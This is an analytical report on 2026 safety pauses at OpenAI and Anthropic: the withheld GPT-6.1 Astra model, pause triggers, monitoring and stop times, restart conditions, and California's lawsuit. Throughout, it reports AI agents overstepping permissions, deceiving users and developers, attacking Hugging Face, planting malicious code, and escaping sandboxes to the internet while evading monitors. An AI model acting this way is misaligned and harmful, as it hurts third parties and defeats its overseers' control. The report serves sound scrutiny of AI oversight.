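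Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its permissions and on telling users about its work. She gave no figure for that bar. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes her describing the decision as a trade-off in which the company has to find "the right line" between a model that oversteps and one that gives up too easily.

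On the public evidence, OpenAI made the decision by judgement, on grounds it had stated in advance. Since the GPT-4o withdrawal, it had counted deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. By September, it also required models of Astra's class to pass alignment tests before employees could use them widely, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It may also have had a numerical limit for GPT-6.1, since it once told METR that it sets internal thresholds. But it has not published one, so outsiders cannot check by how much the model missed it, or whether an earlier model would have failed too.

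A simple rule would have been enough in this case: a new model may not be more deceptive than the one it replaces, or overstep its permission more often. GPT-6.1 Astra fails on both counts. OpenAI could publish this rule without revealing anything sensitive. The rule would also need a fixed limit, as in the change plan for Fibresolve.

OpenAI has not published a restart condition either. In November, it said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's standards. OpenAI plans to find out why the model got worse and to keep improving the underlying version, which may become part of a later GPT-6 model. If the next release has a different name, readers will need its scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, alongside the old scores, to see what changed.

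The decision also applied only to the public release. ITPro reports that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. Jain said that development must be safe inside the company too, but that the bar for users is extremely high. A lower internal bar is reasonable for many products but harder to defend for agents that overstep their permission, because several of OpenAI's 2026 incidents began in its own training and testing. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model in the most recent of these, so the company had reason to stop it without waiting for it to cause harm.

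Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but calls it "incredibly worrying" that a private company makes this decision at all. Customers were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and a less scrupulous rival could take advantage of the delay. Jackson doubts that the announcement was a publicity stunt, because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. His main point holds even if OpenAI acted well, because no outside body could have made it give up the launch, and a different chief executive could make the opposite choice on the same test results.

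### Outside evidence about the same models

On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date and far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. According to Jackson, these included inventing identities to deceive software developers and adding malicious code to public projects. The Next Web reported that Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

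The two accounts can both be true. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, and the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation. The head of AISI's team still found the behaviour concerning, because the model was unsure of this and also attacked targets it had described as real. Customers use a version with more protection. But anyone who read only OpenAI's results would have expected the opposite ranking of the two models.

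One of OpenAI's tests illustrates how this can happen. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and added tempting targets that a model could break into instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted a break-in in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Even 100 tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a model trained to avoid one kind of temptation may still give in to another. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training and to add that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI deserves credit for the correction, but customers had already started using the model.

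Company accounts are also weak evidence about causes. In its review of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI blamed a combination of training changes. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an OpenAI employee had earlier said that the update launched with a system message (the model's standing instructions) that had unintended effects. Both explanations could be true, but an outsider would need the training records and the old instructions to find out how much each contributed. The difference matters because rewriting instructions takes minutes and retraining a model takes much longer.

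These accounts also omit how decisions were made. The announcements of 1 and 3 September give OpenAI's conclusions about Astra, but not what its Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the company's leaders followed that advice.

Finally, the list includes only cases that became public. OpenAI had to explain the GPT-4o update because millions of users could see the flattery, and it chose to announce its findings about Astra. A model that a company quietly held back, or released after waiving a rule, would not be on the list, so these cases can't show how often release rules change a decision. If companies published the number of release reviews they held each year and how many led to a delay, a restriction or a refusal, outsiders could compare that rate with the one at the British financial firms whose boards approved more than 90% of major changes.

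## Pauses at AI companies in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own training, testing and internal use in 2026, as well as holding back finished models. The table lists the main stoppages that became public.

| Date | Event | Detection | Who stopped what | Duration | Restart condition | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in July | A problem with a model that works for long periods | Not established | OpenAI: internal use of the model | Not established | Not established | None known |
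| July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face noticed first. OpenAI made the link on 20 July | OpenAI: research runs that could execute code or use internet tools | Varied by run | OpenAI judges each run safe to resume | No |
| By 18 August | The July attack, and early evidence about Astra's abilities | As above and below | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks. Largest run: until 28 August | Stronger security and monitoring. Largest run: more evidence of alignment | Probably not |
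| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in Astra | A few days of tests | OpenAI: Astra work below a new security standard | Varied. Much was still stopped on 18 August | The work meets the standard | In part |
| Disclosed 31 August | Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | Up to four months | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Not established | None known |
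| 20 September | An OpenAI model in training reached the internet without permission | A monitor raised an alert during the run | OpenAI: the run, then all other work with tools on its most capable models | 11 days. The run itself never resumed | The gap is closed and further attack tests are done | The run: apparently. The wider pause: no |
| Announced 30 November | None | None needed | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Better security and alignment | No |

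OpenAI acknowledged in July that Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own models. OpenAI made that connection a week after the attack ended.

Anthropic may have taken longer to notice its own incidents. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July the company disclosed breaches dating back to April, which happened during misconfigured evaluations. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described the company's pauses, which were probably a response to those breaches.

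According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's August announcement was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety. This is true only if the July halts to internal use and research runs don't count as development.

### Rules in advance or decisions afterwards

A published rule can have caused a pause only if the company wrote it before the event, its condition was met, and it covered the work that stopped. Executives might have stopped the work even without the rule, so meeting this test doesn't prove that the rule caused the pause.

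The July halt to research runs fails the test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not require the company to stop research when its agents attacked somebody, unless the unreleased model involved had reached Critical, and OpenAI did not say that it had. The framework did govern the review, since OpenAI planned to take its findings to its Safety Advisory Group and board committee under it, but the company decided to halt the runs only after the attack.

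OpenAI's August slowdown of Astra is harder to classify. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the framework required it. Fortune says that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a Critical risk, and that the framework committed the company to pausing at that level. But OpenAI did not classify Astra as Critical until 1 September, so the condition for a halt had not strictly been met in August. The restrictions fit the framework's separate rule for models that OpenAI expects to reach that level.

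The two-week pause also covered other models, and the dates suggest that it had a different cause. On 18 August, OpenAI described it in the past tense, while saying that its largest planned run "remains on hold". If the two weeks were over by then, they had begun by 4 August, and OpenAI dates its finding that Astra might be Critical to 7 August. In that case, the formal finding could not have prompted the pause, though early test results might have.

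OpenAI's explanations don't settle the matter. In its statement, the company names both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for urgency, and says it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework. According to Fortune, it also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This suggests that executives weighed several worries together and then chose what to stop.

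The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* gives the framework more credit. It notes that OpenAI had already tightened controls in June as its models neared the top level for biology, and sees the August slowdown as part of the same process. The framework probably did make staff look for dangerous abilities and prepare safeguards, but this is weaker evidence about pauses, because a company can tighten its controls without stopping anything.

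### The September rule that worked late

A published pause trigger apparently covered the September incident. In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI had said that its monitoring system would page the safety, security and research teams if it found a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams were then "expected to pause the activity" unless they could conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

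On 20 September a monitor detected that a model in training had reached an outside service, and a person acknowledged the alert. The run continued for about two and a half hours until staff shut it down by hand, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped.

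If this was a highest-priority alert, the August rule required a stop about two hours earlier. The alert was true, so nobody could have shown conclusively that it was false. The rule's wording may have contributed to the delay, because it gave the duty to three teams instead of one named person and used "expected to", which sounds less firm than "must". OpenAI has not said that either caused the confusion.

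The wider pause that followed was a new decision. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. That assumption had failed, and OpenAI "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. No rule it had published by then required other runs to stop when a safety case failed. Eight days after the incident, its new training guidelines included such a rule.

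Throughout the year, OpenAI introduced new measures after problems had occurred. The 30-minute rule followed the July attack, and Control Room, the central system for stopping runs, followed the confusion in September. On 16 September, after criticism of late disclosures, OpenAI also published a framework for reporting incidents.

This is partly because the older rules were written for a different risk. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the Preparedness Framework dates back to 2023. The framework mainly addressed what a released model might help people do, whereas the 2026 incidents happened during the company's own tests and training. Rules written after one incident can still serve as advance rules for the next, but the September run shows that staff also have to rehearse them.

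### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic's executives moved pretraining of the company's next model from November to January, although no published rule required the delay. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He says that the delay did not result from an incident or from a credible concern that one had occurred.

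Anthropic's current policy requires such a delay only while the company believes it has a significant lead. Amodei describes the leading American companies as close together, so Anthropic's delay probably went beyond what the policy required.

### How long a stop takes

We apply the exposure formula to OpenAI's published times, assuming an agent takes ten actions a minute. The formula multiplies the agent's action rate by the total time taken to detect and stop a problem. We count the staff review as stopping time because people already know by then that something may be wrong.

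| Stage | Part of the formula | Longest time OpenAI gives | Actions by one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first harmful action until the monitor picks it up | Detection | None stated | Unknown |
| From then until an alert goes out | Detection | 30 minutes (a target) | 300 |
| Staff review of a top-priority alert | Stopping | 30 minutes | 300 |
| From the instruction to stop until the model can do no more | Stopping | 35 seconds | About 6 |

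The known stages add up to about 606 actions. OpenAI plans to cut Control Room's 35 seconds to zero, which would avoid six of them, or 1%. Pausing a run as soon as a top-priority alert goes out, and reviewing the alert afterwards, would avoid 300.

Pausing first would cause more interruptions. If a run had two false alerts a day and stopped for half an hour each time, it would lose an hour, or about 4% of the day. With 20 false alerts a day, it would lose ten hours, and staff would soon ask to drop the rule. OpenAI could count its false alerts to choose between the two approaches, and publishing that count would let others judge the choice.

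At ten actions a minute, the September run would have taken about 1,500 actions in the two and a half hours before staff stopped it. An instruction sent through Control Room would have cut this to about six actions if sent when the alert was acknowledged, or 306 if sent after a full 30-minute review. The faster switch would have helped only if somebody had been sure that they were allowed to use it.

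A stop switch would not have helped in July, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. At our assumed rate, an agent active throughout would have taken 36,000 actions. OpenAI had no monitor running on the model that escaped, so how soon it detected the attack depended on the victim.

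### What the pauses cost and what carried on

Neither company has given a figure for the cost of its pauses. In its August statement, OpenAI referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November it said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Outsiders can more easily check how long the pauses lasted. The two-week pause and the 11-day pause took up 25 of the 73 days from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack, to 1 October.

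The 25 days only roughly measure the time lost, because OpenAI held its largest planned run for longer while other work continued. During August it ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to see how its models behaved, and it moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. Some Astra training did not have to stop because it already met the new standard. The August measures also did not prevent a major launch, since OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

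The September pause was broader, but it covered only the most capable models, and only when they were used with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed "internal inference" on 1 October, which suggests that customers could use its products throughout the pause.

Monitoring is an ongoing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing used for the work it monitors, although the figure varies a lot between jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra computing. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its computing it monitors, so the total increase is unclear. If it monitored 40%, for example, its overall computing use would rise by 8%.

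Much of what Anthropic gives up by pausing is staff time. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment. If 100 people moved for only six weeks, the company would lose about 11.5 person-years of work on more powerful models. The moves may well last longer than the delay.

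The six-week delay would lengthen a 182-day development cycle by 23%. Anthropic's current models remain on sale and its research continues on a smaller scale, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, which cites Anadolu Agency. If the smaller experiments improve the eventual training run, Anthropic will lose less than six weeks of progress.

UA.News also reports two less noticed delays at Anthropic. The company postponed the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and it put off full internal use of an advanced model for more testing. Delays like these may improve safety as much as a pause in pretraining, because they apply to models that already exist.

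### How the companies justified restarting

After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed its stopped research jobs one by one and decided whether each could safely resume. Some jobs restarted under new controls, and others needed further changes. Reviewing jobs separately is slower than lifting a pause all at once, but it prevents a strong case for resuming one job from justifying the restart of another with a weaker case. It also leaves many small decisions that outsiders never see.

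OpenAI set two conditions for ending the September pause. It had to confirm that the gap was closed and do more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). The system could fail the first condition, but OpenAI could meet the second just by carrying out the attacks, whatever they revealed.

OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some of them reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws they found and improved its systems for monitoring and stopping runs. It justified the restart by saying it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

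That wording still allows a route that takes real effort or one that the monitors would notice. The original safety case depended on the model being unable to reach the internet at all. OpenAI says it made the repairs, so its actual standard may have been higher than its wording. Publishing a pass mark at the start of the pause would have removed the doubt.

Finding and repairing many flaws is also ambiguous evidence. The search may have caught nearly all of them, or there may have been so many that plenty remain. Two teams working separately could help to distinguish these cases. Suppose the first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 12 are the same. The estimated total is

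20 × 15 / 12 = 25

The teams have found 23 different flaws between them, so about two remain. If both teams had found only three of the same flaws, the estimated total would be 100 and about 68 would remain. The method assumes that the teams search independently. Two teams that used the same AI model would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate of those remaining too low. Even so, a rule such as "restart when the estimate is below three" would be firmer than a promise to do more testing.

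No outside body is known to have approved the restart. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Their review was separate from the September pause, so it is not evidence for or against restarting, but it does show that outsiders could find flaws the company had missed.

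OpenAI made one decision that was stricter than its restart condition. It said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

Anthropic's restart condition is vaguer than either of OpenAI's. The company may extend the delay if its work on security and alignment has not produced adequate results by January. Amodei reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that number means little without a count of the issues that remain or a measure of how serious the fixed ones were. Before January, Anthropic could still publish the tests that the new standard requires.

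### Restraint or discretion

These pauses were restraint in the ordinary sense, because both companies gave up something valuable when no law or regulator required it. OpenAI stopped work on models that its framework did not cover, without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. Anthropic delayed its next model without an embarrassing incident to prompt it. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, stresses that Anthropic made several other sacrifices alongside the delay, including moving researchers to safety work.

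Amodei argues that such choices spread because people choose to work at Anthropic for its responsible practices, and competitors copy those practices to recruit. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. These are a chief executive's claims about his own company. There is some evidence of this copying, since OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators, although its first agreements gave them much less access.

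But the companies themselves chose what to stop and decided when the evidence was good enough, and they announced most of this late. Outsiders learned of the August pause after it had apparently ended, and of the September restart three weeks after it happened. Anthropic revealed its delay on the last day of the month when pretraining was due to begin. Outsiders cannot confirm that the run would otherwise have started on time, because chip shortages or unfinished software can also delay training.

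The companies' attitudes also changed quickly. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (19 August 2026), Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own. Axios observed in August that neither company was actually stopping and that the industry had settled on the milder word "pacing".

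According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK stresses that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many were probably minor, and OpenAI found some only when it reviewed old records. Only a few are known to have led to a wider pause. Without a published severity scale, outsiders can't tell whether the company paused for the most dangerous incidents or for those most likely to attract attention.

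The pauses are good evidence that executives will accept a delay of a few weeks when they are worried. They offer little evidence that a rule would make unworried executives do the same, because the public record contains no case in which a pause trigger stopped a run that a company's leaders wanted to continue. The longest of these pauses lasted only weeks, so nobody knows how either company would behave if the safety work took a year.

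Discretion has another drawback, even when executives use it well. Product teams and rivals could not have predicted these pauses, so the teams had no reason to prepare for them and the rivals had no reason to hold back in turn. A company that published the standard behind each pause, and promised to apply it next time, would get more benefit from the same delay.

### California's suit against OpenAI

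Outside enforcement did not cause any of OpenAI's pauses. California sued the company on 16 November, 18 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and more than six weeks after the September pause ended. *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Other attorneys general are investigating.

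*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that unsafe testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

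California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI has called the incident unprecedented. These descriptions could both be accurate. Nobody needed to predict an attack on Hugging Face to write a rule that stops a test whenever an agent acts outside it. Such a rule also needs a monitor, though, which the model did not have.

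OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI's spokesman also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press report. Anthropic's breaches support OpenAI's first point, but they don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care, since two companies can make the same mistake. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported.

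The state asks for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the complaint names two OpenAI entities. If a court treated the 80 reported incidents as 80 violations, the total would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

That would not affect a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person the statements misled, reaching $500 million for 100,000 people. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. This could matter more than the penalties, but the profits would be hard to calculate for models still in testing.

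The suit may also lead companies to record fewer incidents, because the 80 incidents came from OpenAI's own reports and other companies may expect their logs to appear in a complaint. The state can limit this by demanding documents, as it did with a subpoena in October. Independent researchers also help. Reuters notes that OpenAI and other companies disclosed some incidents only after such researchers had discovered them.

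The most useful remedy for future pauses would be a court order on how OpenAI trains and tests its models. The order could make OpenAI's 30-minute rule binding, name the person who must stop the run, and require an outside assessor to confirm the repairs before the run resumes. A repeat of September's two-and-a-half-hour delay would then breach a court order instead of an internal expectation. An order that only required safe testing would be as vague as the companies' own policies. Courts are too slow to start a pause themselves, but they can punish a company for ignoring an existing trigger.
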